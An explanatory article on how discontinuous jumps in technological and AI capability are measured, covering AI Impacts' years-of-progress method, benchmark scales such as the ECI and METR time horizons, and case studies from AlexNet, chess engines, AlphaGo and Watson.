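# Discontinuous capability jumps in AI and how they should update risk estimates

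## What a discontinuous jump is and how its size is measured

Researchers track progress in artificial intelligence (AI) mainly through benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks given to successive systems. The best score usually rises gradually, but occasionally a new system scores far above the trend in earlier results. This is called a discontinuous jump. Such jumps matter for estimates of the risk of harm from AI because a dangerous ability that arrives years early leaves less time to prepare for it. However, an apparent jump can also come from a quirk of the test or from a past trend that was poorly understood. Judging what a jump means for risk first requires a way to measure its size.

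*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, from AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above what its past trend would predict. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means a system about as capable as people across the full range of tasks.) The size of a discontinuity is the number of years that progress at the old rate would have taken to produce the same gain. After a five-year jump, for example, the measure is where the old trend would have put it five years later.

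### The calculation

The calculation starts from a list of records and their dates. A researcher decides what shape the past trend has, usually a straight line or steady exponential growth, and from which year it runs. As AI Impacts (2019) explains in its account of the method, the old yearly rate is simply the average progress between the first and last points of that stretch. Then comes the new record. Subtract the previous record from it, divide by the old yearly rate, and take off the years that passed in between:

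size of jump = (new record − previous record) ÷ old yearly rate − years elapsed

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives a hypothetical example. Five years ago the record was 600 units, progress had been running at two units a year, and a new device now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years. Extrapolating the old trend to the present gives the same answer. The trend would have reached 610 units by now, and the device is 190 units above that, which equals 95 years of progress at two units a year. For an exponential trend, the same arithmetic works on the logarithms of the values.

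The measure subtracts elapsed years, so a field that stands still for a century and then makes a century's progress in a day counts as having made no jump. AI Impacts also excludes first appearances. The first scooter of a new brand, for example, raises the number of such scooters from zero to one, which would count as infinitely many years of progress but is unimportant.

AI Impacts reports jumps of ten years or more. It calls those of a hundred years or more large and the others moderate. It also marks a jump as robust if a researcher judges that it clearly breaks from a trend regular enough to extrapolate. Researchers make this judgement without a formula, and it greatly reduces the count. Of the 88 jumps that AI Impacts found in the history of technology, only 20 counted as robust.

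### AlexNet at ImageNet 2012

ImageNet was a yearly contest, begun in 2010, in which programs labelled photographs. In 2012, AlexNet, a convolutional neural network (a program that learns small image filters from examples), mislabelled 16.4% of the photographs. Every other team that year mislabelled at least 25%. Many people date the current era of AI from this result.

The best entries in the ImageNet competition mislabelled 28.2% of the images in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, an improvement of 2.4 percentage points a year. In 2012, AlexNet lowered the error rate by another 9.4 points, which would have taken 3.9 years at the earlier rate. Subtracting the one year that had actually passed gives a jump of 2.9 years.

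Error rates are unlikely to fall in a straight line, though, because cutting an error rate from 50% to 49% is much easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* therefore repeats the calculation with the logarithm of the error rate and with its reciprocal. It finds jumps of about three years on the linear scale, four on the logarithmic and six on the reciprocal. The table shows these calculations and the error rate that a program would have needed in 2012 to make a ten-year jump.

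| Scale | Gain, 2010 to 2011 | Gain, 2011 to 2012 | Size of jump | Error needed for a ten-year jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 2.4 points | 9.4 points | 2.9 years | impossible |
| Logarithm (base 2) of the error rate | 0.13 | 0.65 | 4.1 years | 9.7% |
| 1 ÷ error rate | 0.33 | 2.22 | 5.7 years | 13.3% |

Measured by plain error rate, even a program that labelled every ImageNet picture correctly would have scored a jump of 9.75 years, just short of the ten-year threshold. The size of a jump is measured in years of progress at the previous pace, and ImageNet error was already falling fast enough to reach zero in another eleven years. A ten-year threshold suits bridges and ships better than a contest in its third year. This explains much of why AlexNet falls short of the threshold even though people remember it as a revolution. The other reason is that people remember AlexNet mostly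 for what came after it, when the field switched to neural networks and practical uses followed. The measure leaves this out because it only compares a single result with the earlier trend.

The finding that AlexNet was not a ten-year jump is fragile. The earlier trend is based on only two contests, and AI Impacts calls its shape "entirely ambiguous". If the best team of 2010 had mislabelled 27.0% of images instead of 28.2%, the trend would look half as steep. On the reciprocal scale, AlexNet's jump would then grow from under six years to about twelve, which would make it a discontinuity. The safest description is that AlexNet brought several years of progress at once, though the earlier rate of progress is too uncertain to say how many.

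### One-off shifts, changes of pace and their causes

After a jump, progress may continue at the old rate from a higher level, as it does after a one-off shift, or the rate may change. A change of pace is a lasting change in the rate, and it may or may not begin with a jump.

For a forecast, whether progress has jumped once or changed pace matters more than the size of the jump. Take a measure that gains one unit a year. A one-off jump of five years' progress puts it five units ahead of the old trend and keeps it there. If the pace doubles without a jump, the measure starts level with the old trend and is five units ahead after five years and ten units ahead after ten. Many historical cases combine the two. In 1956 a British research aircraft, the Fairey Delta 2, set an airspeed record that represented 19 years of progress at the old rate, and AI Impacts finds that the record then rose by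 129 miles per hour a year, up from 16. After the printing press, the doubling time of European book production fell from 104 years to 43. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes a recent change of pace in AI around the reasoning models of 2024. When a new record is set, nobody can tell which of the two has happened until there are later records to compare it with.

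Jumps with the same shape can have different causes. Some come from a single change, such as a new algorithm, but often several changes arrive together. AlexNet combined a neural network design with fast graphics processors and a far larger collection of labelled photographs than earlier ones. The first nuclear weapons drew on newly discovered physics and on the Manhattan Project, which cost about $23 billion in 2018 money. Crediting one ingredient requires removing the ingredients one at a time and measuring again, which is impossible for most historical cases. The cause affects what to expect afterwards. Rivals can copy an algorithm within months, while a jump that came from a sudden rise in spending will recur only if spending rises as sharply again.

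Developers can also bunch many small improvements into one release. A company that publishes nothing for a year and then releases a year's ordinary progress at once produces a large step on a chart. AI Impacts would measure the size of this step as zero, because it subtracts the elapsed year from the year's worth of progress.

### How often technologies jump

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) summarizes a survey in which AI Impacts applied this method to 37 technological trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages. Ten events produced large robust jumps: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the Paris Gun (a German long-range cannon of the First World War), the first intercontinental missile, and the superconductor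 YBa2Cu3O7. Five more produced moderate robust jumps. Another 48 put some measure at least ten years ahead of the best guess at its trend, but the trend was so unclear that the departure was hardly remarkable.

AI Impacts found at least one large robust jump in 12 of the 38 trends in its full data, or 32%. Such jumps made up 1.4% of new data points and 14% of all progress in an average trend. The two AI measures in the survey, image recognition and the rating of chess programs from 1984 to 2018, contained no jump of ten years.

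Those percentages are not a base rate, meaning how often something happened in a class of comparable past cases, because AI Impacts was looking for jumps. It gathered about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching Google's image results for abrupt graphs, and it did not finish investigating about fifty of them. AI Impacts treats the 32% as a loose upper bound. Its annual figure, about one large robust jump per trend in a thousand years, tends to understate how often jumps happen, because some trends include millennia of poor data and slow change. Grace also calls much of the data "at least somewhat unreliable" and says that the methods involve many judgements.

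Nuño Sempere, a forecasting researcher, tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors had presumably not been thinking about discontinuities. He read briefly about each and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had none. He called 12 of the jumps big, which is 24% of the technologies. He guessed that a third of those 12 would count as large and robust by AI Impacts' standards. From that estimate of four in 50, he drew a rough prior of 10% that a technology ever makes such a jump.

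Sempere estimated the yearly chance of a big jump from how long past jumps took to occur. Excluding printing, the technologies that had a big jump took an average of 88 years to do so, counted from 1750 or from their own beginnings if those came later. That suggests a chance of about 1% a year for a technology of the kind that jumps, and 0.1% a year for a technology we know nothing about. For AI, he raised the figures to 30% and 2%, based on forecasting experience and without a formal argument.

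His list is less selected, but his evidence is weaker. He judged most cases from an encyclopedia entry, and he thought his own interest in discontinuities might have led him to see too many. The items on his list also vary in breadth. Unlike condoms, robotics includes many technologies, any of which may have jumped at some point.

Both counts suggest that large, clear jumps occur in a minority of technologies and are rare in any one year. The counts are less relevant to AI benchmarks than they may seem, because a large jump here means a century of progress. On a benchmark that is only three years old, people argue about jumps of six months or a year, and neither count gives the frequency of jumps that small.

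### Four jumps that mislead

The survey's individual cases are in some ways more useful than its totals, because in several of them the number of years is correct but misleading.

The first transatlantic telegraph cable, which worked for about a month in 1858, was a jump of 2,085 years in the speed of sending a 140-character message across the ocean. The cable carried 98 words in 16 hours, or about six words an hour. At that rate, a 1,400-word text would have taken more than nine days, and Grace notes that a ship was faster for messages longer than roughly that. Someone tracking the speed of long letters would therefore have recorded no progress in 1858.

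In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew from Newfoundland to Ireland in a converted bomber, at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Measured by how quickly a military load could cross the Atlantic, this was a jump equal to 351 years of progress at the previous rate. Aeroplanes had been getting steadily faster for sixteen years, but those gains didn't count on this measure until a plane could fly the 1,600 or so miles needed to cross. The Wright brothers' first machine could already do about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of a record-setting liner in 1909, but it could fly only hundreds of feet. Grace estimates that if it had had the range to cross in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships.

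This type of jump can be predicted. A ballistic missile has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, while the previous record, set by an aircraft, was a few hundred knots. Anyone who had followed the range of rockets before 1957 could have known that the speed record would jump as soon as one crossed. The same can happen on a test that gives no credit for partial work. A system may improve for years on each step of a task and score zero until it can do the last one.

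The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. That put it about 400 years ahead of the trend in the Royal Navy's largest warships, which serve as a proxy for ships in general. One weakness of this case is that the engineers showed a ship of that size could float, but not that it was useful. It never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years, until its owners sold it and it was used to lay the second telegraph cable. Nobody built a larger ship for about forty years. The 400-year figure also depends on the curve used for the trend. Warships had been growing faster than exponentially, and measured against a curve that fits this growth and reaches infinity in the late 1860s, the ship was only 11 or 13 years early.

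Measuring a jump in years of progress can also understate its importance, as it does for high-temperature superconductors. A superconductor carries current without resistance below a certain temperature, and from 1911 the highest known such temperature rose by about 0.41 degrees a year. Theory seemed to rule out anything much above 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around that limit, and in 1987 a related one, YBa2Cu3O7, passed 90 kelvin, a jump equal to 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. Someone who expected that rate to resume would have predicted a rise of about four degrees over the next decade. AI Impacts puts the new rate at 5.7 degrees a year, or 57 in a decade. The 140-year figure leaves out this faster rate, which mattered more than the jump itself.

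### Scales for comparing AI systems

This arithmetic requires a scale on which equal distances mean equal progress. Metres and knots roughly meet that requirement for bridges and ships. The percentage of questions an AI model answers correctly meets it much less well, which is partly why Epoch AI built its Capabilities Index (ECI).

The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and borrows from item response theory, the statistics behind many school and aptitude tests. Each model gets one number for its capability, C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, which is high if scores on it climb steeply once models come within reach. The expected score is

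score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If the benchmark has a slope of one and a model starts two units below its difficulty, the model's score rises from 12% to 27%, 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98% as its capability increases one unit at a time. The same improvement adds 23 points in the middle of the curve and three at the top. On a benchmark with a slope of three, one unit through the middle raises the score from 18% to 82%. Someone who plotted only that benchmark would report a large jump followed by a plateau, even though the models had improved at a steady pace.

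The standstill is called saturation, when the best scores are so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates models. Saturation also makes capability estimates less precise, because very different models all score in the high nineties. In a toy calculation in *A benchmark is a sensor*, a score of 95% on one benchmark gives an estimate with a margin of four ECI points either way, while a score on a more sensitive part of the curve gives a margin of less than one.

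Ho and colleagues estimated each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope by finding the values that together best reproduce 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. No model has to take every test. If some models took both an old benchmark and a new one, their results place both on the same scale. The scale can therefore cover early models that would score zero on today's tests and recent ones that would get full marks on the old ones. The fit doesn't use release dates, but the capabilities of the leading models still rise along a fairly straight line over time, at about 0.55 units a year. A model that came out 0.55 units above the line would therefore be a jump of one year.

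The public index uses the same method with different units. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and by June 2026 it was drawing on 41 benchmarks. Only differences between scores are meaningful, and a ten-point difference should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. That depends on the method giving every benchmark an S-curve of the same form, and another form would space the models somewhat differently. The index also combines many skills into one number, so a model that excels in one field may rank low, and a developer who tunes a model to well-known tests can make it rank higher than its real ability warrants.

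Changes of pace are harder to detect from the index than its straight line suggests. Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated histories in which the pace doubled, and under realistic conditions it detected the doubling within two to three months. But it also falsely detected a speed-up in an average of 38% of histories that had none. They recommend using the method to flag periods for closer study, with other evidence to confirm.

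The other widely used scale is the time horizon, which expresses capability in human working time. It comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes, METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has an AI model attempt each task six times and fits an S-curve to the model's success rate, which falls as the human time rises. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

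A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, and the model usually finishes them much faster. Its chance of success varies among tasks of that length, so it doesn't have an even chance on each one. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The human times are those of capable newcomers, who lack an employee's background knowledge, and the tasks are tidier than most paid work.

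METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the collection from 170 tasks to 228, but by May 2026 the best models had exceeded the range it could measure, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented an update in November, which adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra have a horizon of about a working week and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

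Since time horizons double at a fairly regular pace, the size of a jump is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings above trend. If the doubling time is four months, a model with twice the expected horizon is a four-month jump, and one with four times the expected horizon is an eight-month jump. Uncertainty in the horizons limits how small a jump anyone can detect. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the usual uncertainty as about a factor of two in both directions, which is four months either way at that doubling time. Some of that error affects all models alike and cancels when one compares them, so smaller jumps may be detectable. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) reanalysed the data and found the same pattern, with plausible errors in the human times moving the horizons by up to a factor of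 2.3 but the doubling time by less than 10%.

A few tasks can substantially change a model's measured horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's first results in March 2025, had a measured horizon of 59 minutes. *How to game the METR plot* points out that it succeeded on about 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours but on none of those that take two to four hours, and those failures lowered the fitted curve.

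Steady exponential growth can register as a jump when it is measured on a plain scale instead of a logarithmic one. For example, the horizon might be one, two, four and eight hours in four successive periods, and 16 hours in the fifth. On a logarithmic scale, the fifth value is exactly on trend. On a plain scale, AI Impacts' formula gives an old rate of 2.3 hours per period, so the last gain of eight hours is worth 3.4 periods. Only one period passed, so the jump is 2.4 periods, or nearly ten months if the horizon doubles every four months.

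Equal gains on a logarithmic scale of time horizon are not always equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty for AI rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. It roughly does over most of the range, but between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than shorter ones. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. A model that crosses this easier range will seem to jump even if it has improved no faster than the models before it.

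## Game-playing programs: chess, Go and Jeopardy!

Researchers compare chess and Go programs on a scale much older than the ECI or the time horizon. The Elo system, which chess federations also use to rank people, gives every player a number, and the difference between two numbers predicts how a match will go. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. A player with a rating d points above an opponent's can expect an average result per game of

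expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d ÷ 400))

This is the same S-curve as in the ECI, with different units. Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 50%. A 100-point advantage raises that to 64%, 200 points to 76% and 400 points to 91%. A program that improves by 100 points should therefore beat its old version by about 64 to 36 in a hundred games.

Each additional 400 Elo points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so linear growth in Elo means exponential growth in those odds. *Performance Trends in AI* (2017) describes tests of the Go program AlphaGo in which exponential growth in hardware produced only roughly linear growth in Elo. Computers have been getting exponentially faster for decades, so one would expect hardware alone to produce a steady rise in Elo.

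### Chess engines

Grace (2013) found in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* that chess programs had improved by about 50 Elo points a year for four decades, and that very roughly half of the gain came from hardware. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses ratings from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against each other on standard computers. The largest jump between 1984 and 2018 came in 2008 and equalled four years of progress at the previous rate, which is noticeable only because ratings otherwise rose so steadily.

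Even the 2008 jump had two causes. The association replaced its test computers with machines that had twice the processor speed and four times as many cores, and the average program gained 120 points. At the same time, a new engine, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. Grace could roughly separate the two effects because two other rating lists, which had kept their hardware, recorded a jump about 120 points smaller. At 50 points a year, the new computers account for 2.4 of the jump's four years of progress.

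Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, never appeared on the Swedish list of chess program ratings because it ran on purpose-built chips and the list covers standard hardware. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* finds that the best program on the list passed the best human rating only in 2006, about 49 years after programs had reached the level of a human beginner.

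The clearest single change in computer chess came in August 2020, when the developers of Stockfish, a free engine, gave it a small neural network. The two main parts of a chess engine are the search, which follows possible sequences of moves, and the evaluation, which scores the position at the end of each sequence. Stockfish's evaluation had been a formula that experts wrote by hand, with terms for concepts such as king safety. The new evaluation is called NNUE, for efficiently updatable neural network, and Yu Nasu introduced it in 2018 for shogi, or Japanese chess.

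An engine like Stockfish evaluates tens of millions of positions a second, which is far too many for an ordinary neural network on an ordinary processor. NNUE is fast enough because of how it represents the board. Its inputs are about 41,000 yes-or-no facts, each stating that a certain piece is on a certain square while the player's own king is on another. Only about thirty are true at any time. Every layer after the first is tiny. The first layer stores a list of numbers for each fact and adds up the lists for the true ones. When a knight moves, one fact becomes false and another becomes true, so the program subtracts one list from the running total and adds another. It has to redo the whole sum only when a king moves.

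Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that the developers trained the network on evaluations of millions of positions after a search of moderate depth. In effect, the network learned to estimate, without searching, the evaluation the engine would have reached by looking several moves ahead. The developers then played the engine with the network against the same engine without it, under two sets of conditions.

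| | 10 seconds per game, 1 processor thread | 20 seconds per game, 8 threads |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 60,000 | 40,000 |
| Wins for the network version | 40% | 32% |
| Draws | 45% | 61% |
| Losses | 14% | 7% |
| Average score | 63.0% | 62.6% |
| Gain in Elo | 92.8 | 89.5 |

At the old rate of 50 points a year, this jump equals a little under two years of progress. The Elo gain was slightly smaller in the longer games, even though the network won 4.8 games there for each one it lost, compared with 2.8 in the shorter games. With more time to think, both versions make fewer mistakes and draw more often, which pulls the average score towards 50%. An Elo gain in chess can therefore shrink with thinking time even as the better program's advantage grows.

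The network achieved this even though the new version examined about half as many positions per second, as Copeland reports in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*. Grace gives estimates of up to 60 points for a doubling of speed, so at equal numbers of positions the network's better evaluation might add as much as 150 points. But those estimates come from weaker engines, and extra speed tends to matter less as engines improve.

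Stockfish 12, the first release with the network on by default, followed within weeks. According to the Stockfish project, it typically wins at least ten times as many game pairs as it loses against Stockfish 11. (A pair is two games from the same opening with colours swapped.) That ratio is consistent with a gain of about 100 points, since in the longer test above the network version won six pairs for every one it lost, and that was worth only 89 points. Comparing the two releases also isolates the network's effect less cleanly, because the developers had retuned the rest of the engine. By 2021 the chess site Lichess was running the network in users' browsers, and in 2024 Stockfish's developers removed the handwritten evaluation. The technique has spread widely among chess and shogi engines but has found little use beyond such games.

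### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

Go programs that used this approach stayed weak for much longer. Players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board to surround territory. The game has too many possible moves to search deeply, and nobody managed to write a good formula for judging positions. From about 2006, the best programs used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of promising moves and judges positions by playing quick, partly random games to the end.

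AlphaGo, from the company DeepMind, added two neural networks to this search: a policy network that proposes moves and a value network that estimates who will win (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*). The policy network first learned to predict the moves of skilled human players, then improved by playing against versions of itself. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. Two of its developers, quoted by Gruber (2016), report that AlphaGo on a single machine won all but one of 500 games against the best other programs. It beat them even after giving them four free moves. In March 2016 a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1.

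Three more versions followed in under two years. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, chart the approximate ratings of the first four and the chips each one used while playing. (GPUs are graphics processors and TPUs are Google's own chips for neural networks.)

| Program | Notable result | Approximate Elo | Chips while playing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | Among the best before AlphaGo | 1,900 | no GPUs or TPUs |
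| AlphaGo Fan | Beat Fan Hui, October 2015 | 3,100 | 176 GPUs |
| AlphaGo Lee | Beat Lee Sedol, March 2016 | 3,700 | 48 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Master | Beat Ke Jie, May 2017 | 4,800 | 4 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Zero | Beat Master 89–11, October 2017 | over 5,000 | 4 TPUs |

AlphaGo Master first appeared online under a pseudonym around the start of 2017 and won all 60 of its games, some against the world's best players (Fortune, 2017). Okun, who covered its match against the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, reports that its developers had trained both of its networks on games its predecessors played against themselves. It needed about a tenth of the computation that AlphaGo Lee used.

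AlphaGo Zero learned without human games at all. It saw only the stones on the board, while earlier versions also received some features that people had designed. One network replaced the two, and the quick random games disappeared. It started with random play and improved by repeating two steps. First, the program plays against itself, using the network to guide a tree search before each move. Then it adjusts the network to predict both the moves the search preferred and the winner of the game. The search usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone, so imitating the search improves the network, and the better network in turn improves the search. In simplified form, training reduces the quantity

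error = (z − v)² − Σ π × log p

Here z is the result of the game and v is the network's forecast of it. The search gives each move a probability π, and the network gives it a probability p. The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the winner, and the second penalises disagreement with the search.

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to none. The Elo formula gives no finite difference for a perfect score, but a program that wins 97% of its games would win a hundred in a row only about one time in twenty. The match therefore suggests a gap of at least about 600 points. Larger differences in the ratings are based on games among DeepMind's own programs.

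*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) then generalised the method in a program called AlphaZero. AlphaGo Zero had relied on the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board gives an equivalent position, which is not true in chess. AlphaZero did not use this symmetry, allowed for draws, and used the same settings for chess, shogi and Go. It also updated a single network continuously, whereas AlphaGo Zero had kept generating games with its best player so far until a new one beat it in at least 55% of games.

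AlphaZero overtook Stockfish in chess after four hours of training, the champion shogi program Elmo in under two hours, and the Go program AlphaGo Lee in eight. These times are short partly because 5,000 TPUs were generating games. Four hours on that many chips equals more than two years on one. In hundred-game matches, the fully trained AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish and drew 72. It won 90, drew two and lost eight against Elmo, and won 60 and lost 40 against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. By the Elo formula, these results correspond to rating leads of about 100, 400 and 70 points.

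The chess result was the most famous of the three, although a lead of 100 Elo points is only about two years of progress in that game. The size of the lead also depends on the match conditions. *Truth from Zero* (2017) reports widespread criticism of how DeepMind set up Stockfish, including the decision to give it a fixed minute per move, whether the move was obvious or critical. In a longer match that DeepMind published in 2018, with normal time limits, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost six and drew 839. That is a score of 57%, or a lead of about 50 points.

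AlphaZero mainly reduced the human work needed to build an expert program. People had spent decades refining Stockfish's handwritten knowledge, and AlphaZero replaced it with a training procedure that needed only the rules of the game. Each game still required its own training run, so the chess-playing AlphaZero could not play Go. OpenAI's *AI and Efficiency* estimates that AlphaZero also reached AlphaGo Zero's level with an eighth of the training computation. In *Building AlphaGo from scratch* (2026), the speaker says work that once took a DeepMind team and millions of dollars now costs a few thousand dollars in rented computing, thanks to language models that write the code.

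Elo ratings predict a program's results against the kinds of opponents it has already played, but they can be badly wrong about a new kind. In 2022 Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program to exploit KataGo, a free successor to AlphaGo Zero. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, even though human amateurs could beat their program. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned its strategy of slowly encircling a group of stones and used it to beat a top program in 14 of 15 games.

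### Whether AlphaGo was above trend

According to Grace, Go programs had been improving by about one stone a year for three decades. A stone is one free move at the start of the game, the usual handicap for a weaker player. Many people took AlphaGo to be a large break from this trend, partly because Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, had expected such a program to be about ten years away.

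Brundage (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, argued just before the match with Lee Sedol that much of the gain came from hardware. In DeepMind's tests, the same program ranged from about 2,200 Elo points with 48 CPUs and one GPU to well over 3,000 with 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs. The smallest version was only slightly better than the Go program Crazy Stone. DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people on the project, while one or two people or a university group typically wrote a Go program. Other programs were already improving quickly with neural networks, and one from Facebook had risen by two or three amateur ranks within months. Brundage also cited a 2011 forecast by Hiroshi Yamashita, who extended the existing trend to predict superhuman play in four years and was only about a year off.

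The hardware argument is weaker for the later versions, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which were more than 1,000 points above AlphaGo Lee but used a twelfth as many chips while playing. However, Silver and colleagues note that both trained for about 100 times as long as AlphaZero took to pass AlphaGo Lee.

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who disagree about how abruptly AI will advance, argued over the size of the jump in a 2021 discussion with Cotra. Christiano first measured it in stones. The AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was four or five stones better than the best programs of 2012, roughly in line with progress of one stone a year. DeepMind's best system of 2017 was about eight stones better still. After subtracting about three stones for extra computing, Christiano estimated that the 2017 system was roughly six years ahead of schedule.

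Yudkowsky suspected that someone had chosen stones as the unit in hindsight because they made progress look smooth, and said that Elo was the obvious measure. Christiano replied that he was treating a stone as a fixed amount of Elo and that the trend had been published before AlphaGo. But the jump was larger when he recalculated it directly in Elo. DeepMind rated its best system about 3,200 points above the programs of 2012, and he estimated the earlier rate of progress at about 200 points a year. At that rate, the gain represented 16 years of progress in five years, which put it 11 years ahead of the trend. At least two of those 11 years came from hardware, and self-play ratings tend to exaggerate differences at the top. His best guess was about ten years.

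The first AlphaGo was probably close to trend, or a few years ahead, after accounting for hardware. By the end of 2017 the AlphaGo series was well ahead, perhaps by five to ten years. The old trend is a weak guide because it describes what a few small groups achieved with little money. Christiano considered this low spending the main reason such rapid progress was possible. A newcomer has less room to make such rapid progress in a field where large companies already spend heavily.

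AlphaGo also looked more sudden than it was because it crossed the narrow range of skill among top human players so quickly. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) finds that programs took more than 30 years to go from human beginner level to superhuman play. The last stage, from a European champion to the best player in the world, took less than two years.

### What Go players learned

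Go players were the first people outside DeepMind to benefit. Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined more than 5.8 million professional moves played between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used a superhuman program to compare the player's chance of winning after that move with the chance after the program's own choice. The quality of human decisions barely changed from 1950 until AlphaGo appeared, then rose markedly. Players also tried new moves more often, and those new moves were better than before.

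An earlier paper by Shin and two co-authors suggests how this happened. The improvement began about 18 months after the match with Lee Sedol, around when volunteers released Leela Zero, a free program based on AlphaGo Zero. Players had apparently learned less from watching AlphaGo's published games than from having a program at home that could analyse any position. Sukwoong Choi and colleagues found the largest improvement early in the game, which fits with players memorising the program's openings. Some of the gain may therefore come from recall rather than deeper understanding, though it still helps players win.

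In this case the program itself carried over, as free copies, in under two years. But the copies only played Go, and professional Go is a small part of the economy.

### Video compression and sorting

AlphaZero needed the rules of a game to work out what position would follow each move. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, instead learns to predict the consequences that matter for its choices, including rewards and the likely outcome. It matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go and set records on a collection of Atari video games. Most practical problems have no exact rulebook, so not needing one made the method easier to use outside games.

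DeepMind and YouTube applied MuZero to video compression. A compression program must decide how much data to use for each frame, and data used on one scene is unavailable for later ones. The task is therefore a sequence of moves with a delayed result. The researchers turned it into a game that MuZero could win or lose by having the system compete against its own past performance on the same video. In February 2022 DeepMind reported that MuZero was handling part of YouTube's live traffic and used on average 4% less data for similar quality.

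DeepMind applied MuZero to YouTube's video compression a little over two years after introducing it and six years after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. The method carried over, but engineers had to redesign the goal and train a new network. The 4% saving in bitrate is valuable to a company that delivers as much video as YouTube, but it is the size of an ordinary engineering improvement and far smaller than the leap in Go.

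In 2023, Daniel Mankowitz and colleagues at DeepMind described AlphaDev, a version of AlphaZero adapted to write short computer programs. Each move adds one low-level processor instruction, and the reward depends on whether the finished program is correct and fast. The researchers used it on routines for sorting a few items, which larger sorting programs call repeatedly. For three items, it found a routine with 17 instructions, one fewer than the best human version they compared it with.

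The maintainers of a widely used C++ library adopted AlphaDev's routines in 2022, more than four years after AlphaZero. DeepMind reported that the routines were up to 70% faster for sequences of five items but only about 1.7% faster for sequences of more than 250,000, where short routines account for little of the work. Programmers who use the library now run the routines without needing AlphaDev. AlphaDev's advantage over human programmers was slim, however. Within weeks of the publication, a programmer named Cassio Neri posted a shorter and faster routine for three items.

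### IBM Watson

IBM's Watson won the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in February 2011, and its victory led to much larger plans outside the game, most of which failed. Watson finished with $77,147, against $24,000 for Ken Jennings and $21,600 for Brad Rutter, the show's two most successful contestants. Contestants hear a clue, often with wordplay, and must press a buzzer before they answer. Watson searched a large store of text for possible answers, scored each one with hundreds of separate methods, and buzzed only if its confidence was high enough.

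Jeopardy! had no record of earlier computer contestants, so nobody can say how many years of progress Watson's win represented. Inside IBM, accuracy had risen gradually over about four years of work, but the public saw the result all at once when the match was broadcast.

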